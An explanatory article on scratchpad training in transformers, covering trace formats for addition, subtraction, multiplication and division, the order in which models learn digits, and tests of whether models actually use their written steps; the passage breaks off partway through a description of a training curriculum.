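# Scratchpad training for arithmetic and Python execution in transformers

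## What a scratchpad is and why written steps can help a transformer

A scratchpad is text in which a language model writes the intermediate steps of a calculation before it writes the answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write out long addition, the terms of a polynomial, and the line-by-line execution of Python programs. A written record of such steps is called a trace. The alternative is direct prediction, in which the model writes only the answer. Much of the later literature uses "chain of thought" for any intermediate text, including steps that a model writes only because a prompt asks for them. Scratchpad training refers more narrowly to training a model to reproduce correct traces generated by an ordinary algorithm.

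A correct answer doesn't show that the network computed it by the steps written in the trace, even though the trace looks like a record of how the model got the answer. Much of the research on scratchpads concerns whether the network uses those steps.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the network processes them. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted mix of information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, each position can use information only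 from itself and earlier positions. The final vector at the last position determines one new token.

One such run through the layers is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one token, which is added to the end of the text before the next pass. If TF stands for the whole network, the first new token is xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ), the second is TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁), and so on. The last layer's output in one pass can affect the first layer of the next pass only through the new token.

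Each training example consists of an input and a target text, and training adjusts the network's weights to make each target token more probable given the correct text before it. For 29 + 57, the target is just the sum in direct prediction, but with a scratchpad it is the steps followed by the sum. Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits so that each digit became a separate token. At test time the model receives only the input and has to continue from its own tokens, including any wrong ones.

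### Why carries and loops are hard in one pass

A transformer that predicts the answer to 147 + 255 directly has to write the 4 in 402 first. The hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the ones column produces a carry. With longer numbers, a carry can pass through a run of columns that each sum to 9, so the first digit of the answer can still depend on the ones digits.

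Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on direct addition of three-digit numbers. The models did well on the first digit when the tens column alone determined the carry, but struggled when that column summed to 9. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that recover a value from a network's internal numbers. As the models produced the first digit of the sum, the probes recovered the sum's ones digit with less than 24% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models look one column ahead and in effect guess when that column sums to 9.

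They calculate that such guessing would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt. But that calculation treats the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum (10 of the 100 digit pairs), so guessing with even odds on columns that sum to 9 would give about 95%. The errors are concentrated in those columns, which is better evidence for the heuristic than the match between the accuracy figures.

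A transformer can still resolve carries in a single pass. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, prove that a transformer of constant size can add two integers of any length, provided that its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Carries can be computed in parallel by first labelling each column by the sum of its digits. A column that sums to 10 or more generates a carry, one that sums to 8 or less kills any incoming carry, and one that sums to 9 propagates it to the next column. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right generates one and every column in between propagates it. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes the classical circuit that uses these labels to add n-bit binary numbers. The circuit merges the labels of neighbouring groups of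 columns and finds all the carries in about log n stages instead of n. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, and the errors on nines suggest that it often does not.

Each round of a loop in a program starts from the values that the previous round left. Some loops collapse into a single operation (adding 920 eight times is adding 7,360), but a program that keeps rearranging five values in a list generally has no known shortcut of this kind. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the composition of permutations of five elements as one of its test problems, which complexity theorists widely conjecture is beyond networks of fixed depth. Multiplication and division, by contrast, are in TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve, as *Transformers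 Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. TC⁰ is also the known upper limit on what fixed-depth transformers can compute without written steps.

A scratchpad mostly makes arithmetic easier for a transformer to learn, since the computation could be done in a single pass. When the task is executing programs, it probably also makes possible some computations that a single pass cannot perform. These claims concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may still handle every short program in one pass.

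Written steps let a transformer do more sequential computation because each step adds passes through the network. Li and colleagues argue that without them, the network's depth bounds the number of computations that can follow one another, while T written steps raise the bound to T. The proofs use the text as storage. In the constructions that Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise, the tokens record the history of a simple computing machine, and the network recovers the symbol in a memory cell by finding the most recent step at which the machine visited that cell. Looking up the latest value of a variable in a Python trace is much the same operation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little, whereas a number proportional to the input length is enough to track any finite set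 of states. They warn that such results concern what a transformer can express and do not directly imply that it can learn to use its steps well.

### Learning to execute programs before 2021

Attempts to make neural networks execute programs are older than transformers. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained recurrent networks, which read text one character at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, to predict what short Python programs print. They allowed single loops but not nested ones, because the network could read the program only once and its memory could not grow. They also had to mix easy and hard examples to make training work. Their network reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit addition, but it was given the correct earlier digits before each prediction, and they expected lower accuracy without them. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*,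 tried the same tasks with a modified transformer. Much larger models still had trouble executing programs. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave a model with 137 billion parameters short Python functions and asked for their output on a given input. From the code alone, it was right 16.4% of the time, or 20.8% after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. No prompt raised its accuracy above 29%. With two input-output examples and no code, it was right 27.2% of the time, more than with the code alone, which suggests that it was matching patterns in the examples more than executing code.

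### The trace for 29 + 57

Nye and colleagues responded by changing the task rather than the network. In their addition format, the target consists of a scratchpad start marker, four lines of working, an end marker, and the answer, in that order.

| Line | Text | What the model must read to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The problem, to copy it; the starting carry is always 0 |
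| 2 | `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9, 7 and the carry 0 in line 1, which make 16; also 2 and 5, to copy them |
| 3 | `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2, 5 and the carry 1 in line 2, which make 8; also the 6, to copy it |
| 4 | `0 8 6` | The last carry and the digits 8 and 6 in line 3 |
| Answer | `8 6` | Line 4, without its leading zero |

The carry appears as a separate digit after the label "C:". The digits still to be added are to the left of the comma, and the finished digits are to the right. Together, these and the carry make up the state, which is the set of values the next step needs. Somebody who saw only line 2 could therefore finish the sum. Twenty-digit numbers need more lines, but each line still adds one pair of digits and one carry.

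The model runs a separate forward pass for each token, so a line of the trace takes more than one pass. In line 2, the digit 6 and the carry 1 come from different passes, and each pass has to work out part of 9 + 7 + 0. The scratchpad also changes the order of work. In direct prediction, the model has to commit to the tens digit before it writes anything about the ones. A simpler fix for that particular problem is the reverse format, in which the model writes the digits of a result starting from the ones place.

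Nye and colleagues gave four reasons to expect a scratchpad to help. First, the amount of computation can grow with the problem, since a longer sum gets more tokens and so more passes through the network. Second, the network need not hold every intermediate value in its internal activations, because later passes can use attention to retrieve values from the text. Third, writing a value down turns it into a discrete token. An internal signal that only weakly indicates a carry becomes a plain 1, so small inaccuracies are less likely to build up over many steps. Fourth, a person can read the trace, see where it goes wrong and revise the format.

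The third of these advantages has a drawback, because wrong tokens are fixed too. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that scratchpads in general help state to persist but do not constrain or validate the move from one state to the next. For example, the format does not stop the model from writing "C: 0" after 9 + 7.

Any gain from scratchpads could also come from traces containing more training information than bare answers. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models trained on addition scratchpads and training them again to predict answers directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, so the extra information does not seem to fully explain the gain.

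### The order of the steps and the computation inside a step

The trace fixes the order in which values appear, but it doesn't show how the network gets from 9, 7 and 0 to 6. Research on direct addition gives some idea of how this may happen. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides addition into subtasks like a schoolchild's: adding a pair of digits, using an incoming carry, and using a carry while passing on another. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that in three-digit addition, probes begin to detect carries around layer 14 and do so almost perfectly by layer 19. However, a probe only shows that a value can be recovered, and the network may not use it.

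In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark present causal evidence for a method much less like the one taught in school. They find that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with what they call the "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face, adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles.

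A model could write a perfect schoolbook trace and still find each column's sum by a method that no school teaches. It could still be running long addition, because long addition specifies what to do with the columns and carries, not how to add single digits. A person who adds the digits on their fingers is doing long addition just as much as someone who has memorised the sums. For the scratchpad format to work, each written step must be small enough for the model to compute in the forward passes that produce it.

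### Three tests of whether a model runs the procedure it writes

**Each step follows from the earlier ones.** Two common scores are answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final answer is right whatever the trace contains, and trace accuracy, the share whose whole trace matches the true one. Neither identifies the kind of error. If line 2 of the example ends in "C: 0", that is a local error, a wrong step from right values. If line 3 then has 7 6, the 7 is a propagation error, because 2 + 5 + 0 is 7 and the step is sound but uses a value that was already wrong. If line 3 has 8 6 instead, the 8 is a restoration error, a right value that does not follow from the values written before it. Answer accuracy counts the restoration error as right and the propagation error as wrong. But the propagation error is better evidence that the model follows the procedure, since the model that ends at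 76 used its written carry, while the model that ends at 86 got its 8 from somewhere else, perhaps straight from the original problem.

To test whether a model uses its written steps, researchers can change a written value and let the model continue. Consistent lines are not enough evidence, because a model that worked out every line afresh from the problem would also produce lines that agree. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on a small model that they had fine-tuned on written multiplication. When they changed one carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7 = 59451, the model went on to write 59471, which is what the procedure gives with the altered carry. When they changed a carry from 0 to 9 during a multiplication by 1, the next digit changed as it should, but the model then copied the original number unchanged as the product. The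 same model can therefore depend on its written values in one step and bypass them in another.

**The procedure still works at new sizes.** Long addition works for any number of digits, so a model that has learned it from sums of up to eight digits should also manage nine and ten, the split that Nye and colleagues used. Correct performance on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. Failure on this test is harder to interpret than failure on the others because a longer sum also brings a longer trace, with tokens at distances that never occurred in training. A model may lose track of the columns even though it can still add any one of them. In programs, size can mean more lines of code, more loop iterations or larger values, and a model may handle one of these and fail on another.

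## Addition and subtraction with different written formats

Nye and colleagues tested their addition format on models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), all pretrained on web pages and dialogue. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested it on 10,000 new sums of the same lengths. They also trained a second set of models on the same sums without the intermediate steps, and these failed at every size tested. With the scratchpad, only models above what the researchers call a critical size solved the task.

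The experiment can't show whether that threshold is the smallest network that can carry out long addition, because smaller models may have needed longer training rather than more weights. Training lasted 5,000 steps of 32 examples, or 160,000 examples in all, so each model saw each sum fewer than two times on average. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 10.6 million parameters, near the bottom of Nye's range, from random weights. It learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly when the examples had the right format.

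### One sum in four formats

Lee and colleagues compared four ways of writing the same sum. In the two scratchpad formats, A stands for digits of the answer and C for the carry.

| Format | 128 + 367 |
|---|---|
| Plain | `128+367=495` |
| Reverse | `$128+367=594$` |
| Simplified scratchpad | `A->5 , C->1`, then `A->9 , C->0`, then `A->4 , C->0`, then `495` |
| Detailed scratchpad | Seven lines, set out below |

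In the plain format, the first digit of the answer is the hardest to predict because it can depend on every digit of both numbers. Lee and colleagues prove this with sums like 999 + 000, where changing any single digit of the second number from 0 to 1 brings the total to 1,000 or more. The last digit is the easiest because it depends only on the ones column.

In the reverse format, each answer digit depends on two digits of the problem and the carry from the previous column. The format doesn't record that carry, but the model can always work it out from the previous column. The two problem digits in that column are enough unless they add up to 9. In that case, the answer digit already written there is 9 if there is no carry and 0 if there is one. The models in Baeumel and colleagues' tests had to guess on such columns because they wrote the leftmost digit first.

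The simplified scratchpad includes the carry in the text, so the model can read it. The model still has to find the right pair of digits in the original problem, which is harder when the numbers have different lengths. In 285 + 43, for example, the second line uses the 8 and the 4, although the 8 is the second digit of its number and the 4 is the first. At the end, the model copies the A digits in reverse order and puts any final carry in front.

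The detailed scratchpad also takes over most of this search.

| Line of the detailed scratchpad | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| `[1,2,8] has 3 digits.` | Copy the first number and count its digits |
| `[3,6,7] has 3 digits.` | Do the same for the second number |
| `[1,2,8] + [3,6,7] , A=[] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` | Copy both lists, take the last digit of each, add them, and split 15 into 5 and 1 |
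| `[1,2] + [3,6] , A=[5] , C=1 , 2+6+1=9 , A->9 , C->0` | Drop the last digit of each list, copy the 5 and the carry, and add again |
| `[1] + [3] , A=[9,5] , C=0 , 1+3+0=4 , A->4 , C->0` | Repeat with one digit left in each list |
| `[] + [] , A=[4,9,5] C=0 , END` | Recognise that no digits remain |
| `4 9 5` | Copy the finished digits |

The only sums left to compute are of two digits and a carry, which have 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Almost everything else is copying. Nye's format falls between the two scratchpads because it keeps the shrinking numbers but doesn't write out a column's sum before splitting it into a digit and a carry.

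### How many examples each format needs

The full training set of 10,000 sums contained all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers requiring zero, one, two and three carries. Lee and colleagues trained separate models on smaller and larger sets and tested them on 10,000 other sums.

The detailed scratchpad reached 100% accuracy with about 1,000 examples and the simplified one with about 2,000. The paper reports a sudden jump in accuracy for the reverse format at around 2,500 examples, but elsewhere says this format needed more than double the simplified scratchpad's 2,000. The larger number may be what it took to remove the last few errors. The plain format never reached 100% and was still below 90% with 10,000 examples.

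Digit order explains less of the plain format's failure than these results suggest. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at each end of every reverse example but used none in the plain examples. When they added dollar signs to the plain format as well, its accuracy with 10,000 examples rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. The reverse format reached 99.97%, so the dollar signs account for about four-fifths of the gap. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length worked equally well.

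In another test, putting a few solved sums in the prompt raised the accuracy of a model trained on plain addition, and sums with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones. Wrong sums can't teach a model to add, so this result also implies that the plain model could do some of the arithmetic it appeared to get wrong. It may have failed to detect where a problem began. Even with the marker, the plain format needed more examples than the reverse format and remained less accurate.

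The sudden jump may occur because learning addition resembles filling in a table whose entry in row i and column j is i + j. This table is a matrix of rank 2, so a simple algorithm can complete it from a small share of its entries. For two-digit addition, this algorithm and the small transformer both went from failure to near-perfect accuracy at about 1,500 examples. But the algorithm can't fill a row with no known entries, whereas the transformer can add numbers missing from its training data. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers from the training data, about half of those available, the reverse model still scored 100% on sums that contained them.

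The reverse model did much worse when a digit was missing from one position in its training data. After training without any 5 in the ones place, its accuracy on sums with a 5 there was 66%. When the 5 was missing from the tens place instead, accuracy was 94.20%. In long addition, 5 + 3 is the same operation in every column, so somebody who has learned it for the tens can do it for the ones. The model transferred some of what it had learned between columns, but it did not apply a single rule for adding digits to all of them. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on ordinary test sums, in the format best suited to the schoolbook method, without having learned all of that method.

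The differences between formats grew with the length of the numbers. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with sums of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits, including every length in the training data. The plain format needed more examples as the maximum length increased, while the other three needed roughly the same number. They also took models that could already add numbers of a given length and trained them on sums one digit longer, together with the shorter ones. The reverse and scratchpad models needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length at each stage, while the plain models needed more at each stage than at the one before. This is consistent with the reverse and scratchpad models reusing a step they had already learned.

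When the new training data contained only four-digit sums, the plain model could no longer add shorter numbers. The model with detailed scratchpads learned to add four-digit numbers and, apart from a brief dip on three-digit sums, stayed accurate on shorter ones.

### Fewer examples, more tokens

A detailed trace is about twenty times as long as a plain sum, so the number of examples alone doesn't show how much training data each format needs. The last column of the table gives the total tokens, calculated by multiplying the number of examples needed by the tokens in each.

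| Format | Examples to reach 100% | Tokens per example | Tokens the model writes per answer | Tokens of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not reached | 13 | 5 | Not reached (130,000 in 10,000 examples) |
| Reverse | About 2,500 to over 4,000 | 15 | 6 | About 40,000 to over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | About 2,000 | 64 | 41 | About 130,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | About 1,000 | 281 | 258 | About 280,000 |

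The detailed scratchpad needs fewer training examples, but the reverse format uses fewer tokens, both in the training data and in use. A model trained on detailed scratchpads writes 43 times as many tokens per answer as one that only writes the answer's digits in reverse order. For addition, needing fewer examples has little practical value, because a short program can generate as many correct sums as needed. It matters more as evidence that smaller steps are easier to learn.

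Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the training settings differed. The scratchpad models trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 819 million tokens counting repeats. The plain and reverse models trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 328 million. So although the scratchpad models needed fewer different sums, they trained on more tokens. But plain sums are so short that the plain model still trained on far more individual examples, so too little training is unlikely to explain its errors.

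The ranking also changes when a model has already learned arithmetic in ordinary notation. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from Ada (the smallest) to Davinci (the largest), on 1,000 examples in each format.

| Task and model | Plain | Reverse | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Davinci | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Addition, Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
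| Addition, Ada | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, Davinci | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction, Curie | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction, Ada | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

For addition, the smallest model with the detailed scratchpad beat the largest with any other format. For subtraction, the reverse format and the simplified scratchpad did worse than the plain format. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers before it could use these formats. That doesn't explain why the same formats helped Davinci with addition, or why Davinci was so much better at plain subtraction than at plain addition. Only the detailed scratchpad worked well across both tasks and all three models. The simplified scratchpad contains the same digits and carries, but with this little training it substantially improved only Davinci's addition.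 Besides the carry, these models seem to have needed the digits laid out next to each other and each column's sum written in full.

### Two ways to subtract

Subtraction is more complicated because the answer may be negative. Lee and colleagues wrote two versions of the detailed scratchpad that handle negative answers differently, and trained their small model on 10,000 examples of each.

In the first version, the model subtracts column by column from the ones place and corrects the result at the end. For 128 − 367, the ones column gives 8 − 7 = 1. The tens column gives 2 − 6, which is negative, so the model borrows 10 and writes 6. The hundreds column gives 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, with nothing left to borrow from. The last line of the working combines −3, 6 and 1 as −300 + 61 = −239.

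The second version is closer to what most people would do. The model first compares the two numbers and writes `128<367`. It then swaps them, subtracts 128 from 367 in the usual way, and puts a minus sign in front of the result.

The second version did considerably worse. In most of its failures, the model picked the wrong number as the larger one at the start of the trace, then carried out the rest of the subtraction correctly.

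The "<" sign is a single token, but it can depend on every digit of both numbers. Subtracting two numbers also compares them, because the first is smaller exactly when the top column needs a borrow that isn't available. The second version therefore requires the model to compute the result of the borrowing before writing any of it, much as plain addition requires it to compute the final carry first. In the first version, the model writes the sign only when it reaches the top column, after writing every earlier borrow.

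The first version also has a difficult step. To go from −300 + 61 to −239, the model must subtract 61 from 300 in a single step, handling the borrows while writing the top digit first. But for three-digit numbers there are only about a thousand corrections of this kind, whereas there are about a million pairs of numbers to compare. A training set of 10,000 examples could include most of the corrections several times, and the model may have mostly memorized them.

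Comparison can also be hard to learn because the first digits of random training numbers usually show which is larger, so the model gets little practice with close pairs. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Shattered Compositionality* when they trained small transformers to sort four random numbers between 0 and 9999. The model reached perfect accuracy on ordinary test problems, but its accuracy at ordering numbers with the same first three digits stalled at around 70%. Lee's second version may also have had too few close pairs in its training data. If so, adding more would have recovered some of its accuracy without any change to the format.

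### The order in which a model learns the digits

The reverse format and Lee's scratchpads start with the ones place, so one might expect a model to master the ones digit first. Zhao and colleagues tested this in their main experiments, using sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999. They trained a network of the same design and size as Lee's on a million examples and measured the error rate for each digit of the answer throughout training.

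The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones, whether it wrote the answer normally or in reverse. It learned the digits in the same order with two other random starting points, and so did networks of 20 million and 100 million parameters and a fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The order was also the same for sums of two numbers.

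For addition, the plain format took fewer training steps than the reverse format, the opposite of what Lee's results would suggest. However, Lee and colleagues measured how many different examples a model needs, while Zhao and colleagues provided a million examples and counted training steps. The studies also used different sums. With two numbers, each step of the reverse format has 200 possible cases. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, so each step has 10⁴ × 4 = 40,000 cases. Putting the ones digit first helps less when each step has that many cases.

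To explain the order of learning, Zhao and colleagues measured the mutual information between each digit of the problem and each digit of the answer. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is zero when knowing X doesn't help predict Y. In the ones column, if three of the four digits are known and the last could be anything, every ones digit of the answer is still equally likely, so a model gains nothing until it has learned the whole rule. For the thousands digit of the answer, however, a model can start with a rough connection and improve on it, because a large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely.

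Once the model can tell what a column carries to the left, the digits in that column become informative about the answer digit there. Suppose that the four tens digits add up to at least 30. If one of them is a 3, the other three must all be 9, so the total is exactly 30 and the column contributes a 0. In the paper's notation, I(aᵢ; eᵢ) is zero for the lower columns, where aᵢ is a digit of the problem and eᵢ is the answer digit in the same column, but I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) is greater than zero, where cᵢ₋₁ is the carry out of that column. Learning the higher digits teaches the model something about these carries, which lets it start learning the lower digits.

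Two experiments support this account. In the first, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model's error rates on all the lower digits then stayed near the 90% expected from guessing. In the second, they left the answers correct but removed the thousands digit from the training objective, so the model got no feedback on it. The lower digits again stayed near 90% error for 800,000 steps. Both experiments used the reverse format, in which the thousands digit comes last, so the model could not use it when writing the ones digit. The model still had to learn the thousands digit in order to learn the ones. Randomising the ones digit instead did not harm learning of the other digits.

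Zhao and colleagues also tried two scratchpads that group digits by place. The shorter one turns 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 into 100(8+8+2+3) + 10(1+5+3+1) + 1(1+6+9+3) and then gives the answer, 2219. The longer one adds a line with the total of each group, 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19), before the answer. Ordinary training took about 60,000 steps. The shorter scratchpad cut this to 10,000 and the longer one to 1,000.

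The shorter scratchpad only copies the digits into groups, so the model still has to do all the adding when it writes the answer. It still cut the number of steps by five-sixths, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in matching up the digits that belong together, although the extra tokens also gave the model more computation.

The scratchpad formats reduced the total number of training tokens as well as the number of steps, even though their examples are longer. At one token per character, and ignoring padding, a plain example has 20 tokens, one with the shorter scratchpad has 56, and one with the longer scratchpad has 77. Over all of training, the shorter scratchpad therefore needed roughly half as many tokens as the plain format, and the longer one about a fifteenth as many.

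Neither scratchpad made the model learn the digits from the ones place upwards. The shorter one left the order unchanged. With the longer one, the model still learned the thousands digit first but learned the other three almost together. The explanation based on carries may account for this change. When the model writes a column's total as 21, it writes the 2, the amount to carry, just before the 1. The value that makes the lower digit easier to predict is then already in the text, so the model no longer has to work it out from what it has learned about higher digits.

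Both of these scratchpads put the hundreds first, so they don't show what would happen with a trace like Lee's, which works from the ones place and records each carry. The evidence about writing the ones first comes from the reverse answers. The reverse model could consult the lower digits when writing the higher ones, but it first learned the patterns that were easiest to pick up from the examples. Partway through training, it wrote lower digits that were no better than guesses and then got the thousands digit right. It must have estimated that digit from the original numbers, because the digits it had just written contained no useful information.

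A model that starts by estimating may still learn an exact method. Zhao and colleagues tested fully trained reverse-format models on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, such as 890 + 109 = 999, where the ones column can decide the first digit and a rough estimate would often fail. The models, which scored above 97% on ordinary sums, scored 98.03% on these when adding two numbers and 95.25% when adding four. By the end of training, they could resolve most of the carries that a rough estimate would miss, even though they had learned the digits in the opposite order from how they wrote them.

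## Multiplication and division, where one written step can be too large

Lee and colleagues' detailed addition scratchpad works because each line adds only two digits and a carry. Multiplication takes far more operations than addition, and a scratchpad has to divide them among its lines. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, got 99% of four-digit additions right when asked for only the answer, but just 13% of four-digit multiplications and 6% of divisions.

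Long multiplication has three parts. First, each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, which takes only the multiplication table. Each product then moves left according to the places of its two digits. In 983 × 43, the 9 and the 4 stand for 900 and 40, so 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 36,000. Finally, all the shifted products are added. Longer numbers require more products and shifts, each as easy as before, but the sum gets harder because it has more terms.

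A trace can list every product and still require the model to do all the addition in one step. In one format from the same paper, the trace for 57257 × 51422 gives the product of 57257 with each of the five digits of 51422, and then the final answer in reverse. To write that answer, the model has to shift and add the five products without writing any intermediate steps.

### Six correct products and a wrong total

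Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small networks on scratchpads for all four operations. They had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and learned from Wikipedia text before they started on arithmetic. In the multiplication format, the model splits both numbers by place, multiplies every pair of parts, and adds the results in one line. One of the models wrote this for 983 × 43:

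| Step | What the model wrote | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 900 × 40 | 9 × 4 = 36 with 3 zeros, 36000 | 36000 |
| 900 × 3 | 9 × 3 = 27 with 2 zeros, 2700 | 2700 |
| 80 × 40 | 8 × 4 = 32 with 2 zeros, 3200 | 3200 |
| 80 × 3 | 8 × 3 = 24 with 1 zero, 240 | 240 |
| 3 × 40 | 3 × 4 = 12 with 1 zero, 120 | 120 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of the six | 43992 | 42269 |

Kasliwal concludes that the sum is the bottleneck because a six-layer network can't add so many terms at once. More terms do make carries harder to predict. With six numbers, a carry can be as large as 5. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the success rate of looking one column ahead falls from 97% with two numbers to 88% with four. With random digits, it would be 85% with four numbers and 75% with six. The columns in Kasliwal's trace are easier than columns of random digits because most of their entries are zeros.

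But carries can't explain the last digit of 43992. Five of the six terms end in 0 and the other is 9, so the total must end in 9. The model's answer is about 4% too large and looks like a rough estimate of the total with arbitrary digits at the end. This resembles the behavior of the partly trained models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which got the leading digits right before the others. Tokenization may also have contributed. Kasliwal used GPT-2's vocabulary, which often combines two or three digits into one token, so the model may have had to produce several digits of the total in a single pass.

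Kasliwal reports that most of the multiplication errors he examined were in the final sum, but he doesn't give a count. His test results suggest that the number of terms isn't the only cause. The model that wrote this trace got 112 of 1,000 multiplications right. In 250 of the 1,000, one number had a single digit, so there were only two products to add (such as 280 + 21 for 7 × 43). Even if all 112 correct answers came from this group, the model got fewer than half of the 250 right. Yet it got 93% of ordinary additions right when the numbers had up to three digits.

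One difference is that the model had a scratchpad for ordinary additions, where it turned 482 + 357 into 700 + 130 + 9 before writing 839, but inside a multiplication trace it had to write the total straight after the terms.

Kasliwal proposes adding the products one at a time, but did not test this. For 983 × 43, the additions would be:

- 36000 + 2700 = 38700
- 38700 + 3200 = 41900
- 41900 + 240 = 42140
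- 42140 + 120 = 42260
- 42260 + 9 = 42269

Each line has only two terms, which Kasliwal says would match the model's existing ability to add two numbers. But the first number in every line has five digits. The model was trained to add only numbers up to 999 and got every four-digit addition in the test wrong, so it would have to learn these longer additions from the new traces.

A much larger model had already used a similar format. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first found that, without written steps, it could learn to add long numbers and multiply a long number by a single digit, but not to multiply two long numbers reliably. So they built the multiplication trace out of the operations it could learn. For 397 × 4429, the trace splits only the shorter number, which gives 1328700 + 398610 + 31003. It then adds the first two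 terms to get 1727310 + 31003, and adds those to get 1758313.

Splitting only one number gives three terms here, instead of the twelve from splitting both. For 983 × 43, splitting only 43 would leave a single addition, 39320 + 2949. But the model then has to work out 983 × 4 in one step, including the carries. This method suits a model that can already multiply by one digit, but the products might have been harder for Kasliwal's much smaller networks.

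The written steps also made learning faster. Liu and Low's model needed almost ten passes through a training set containing every two-digit by two-digit multiplication problem to reach about 90% accuracy when it answered directly. It did about as well after one pass when it wrote out the trace.

### Division one digit at a time

Kasliwal had more success with division, using a format based on the long division taught in school. For 3024 / 6, the steps are as follows.

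| Digits used | Division | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Take 30 | 30 / 6 = 5, because 6 × 5 = 30 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Bring down 2, giving 2 | 2 / 6 = 0, because 6 × 0 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Bring down 4, giving 24 | 24 / 6 = 4, because 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 − 24 = 0 |
| Final quotient | 504 | |

Each step depends only on the divisor, the last remainder and the next digit. The remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so a divisor of 6 allows six remainders and ten next digits, or 60 different steps. Divisors from 2 to 9 together allow 440. Two-digit divisors allow 49,050, and each of those steps also involves a harder multiplication and subtraction.

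The results follow the same pattern. After 30,000 training steps, the model correctly solved 260 of 300 problems with single-digit divisors (86.7%) and 66 of 700 with two-digit divisors (9.4%).

In Kasliwal's earlier format, the model had to estimate large multiples of the divisor. Liu and Low's division trace in *Goat* also subtracts multiples of the divisor from the full dividend, but each multiplier is a single digit followed by any zeros needed. For 8914 / 64, it subtracts 64 × 100, then 64 × 30, then 64 × 9, leaving a remainder of 18. Long division finds the same digits, 1, 3 and 9, but it works with 89, 251 and 594, while the *Goat* trace works with 8914, 2514 and 594.

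A single step in a division trace can also combine several calculations. *Explaining and Tuning* uses steps such as 1677 ÷ 256 = 6, 141, which give only the quotient digit and the remainder. The model has to find 256 × 6 and subtract it from 1677 without writing either operation.

Kasliwal changed the order of the training data along with the division format. The new curriculum had four stages:

1. 30,000 examples, half addition and half subtraction.
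2. 30,000 examples, of which 40% came from the single-digit multiplication table and the rest were addition and subtraction.
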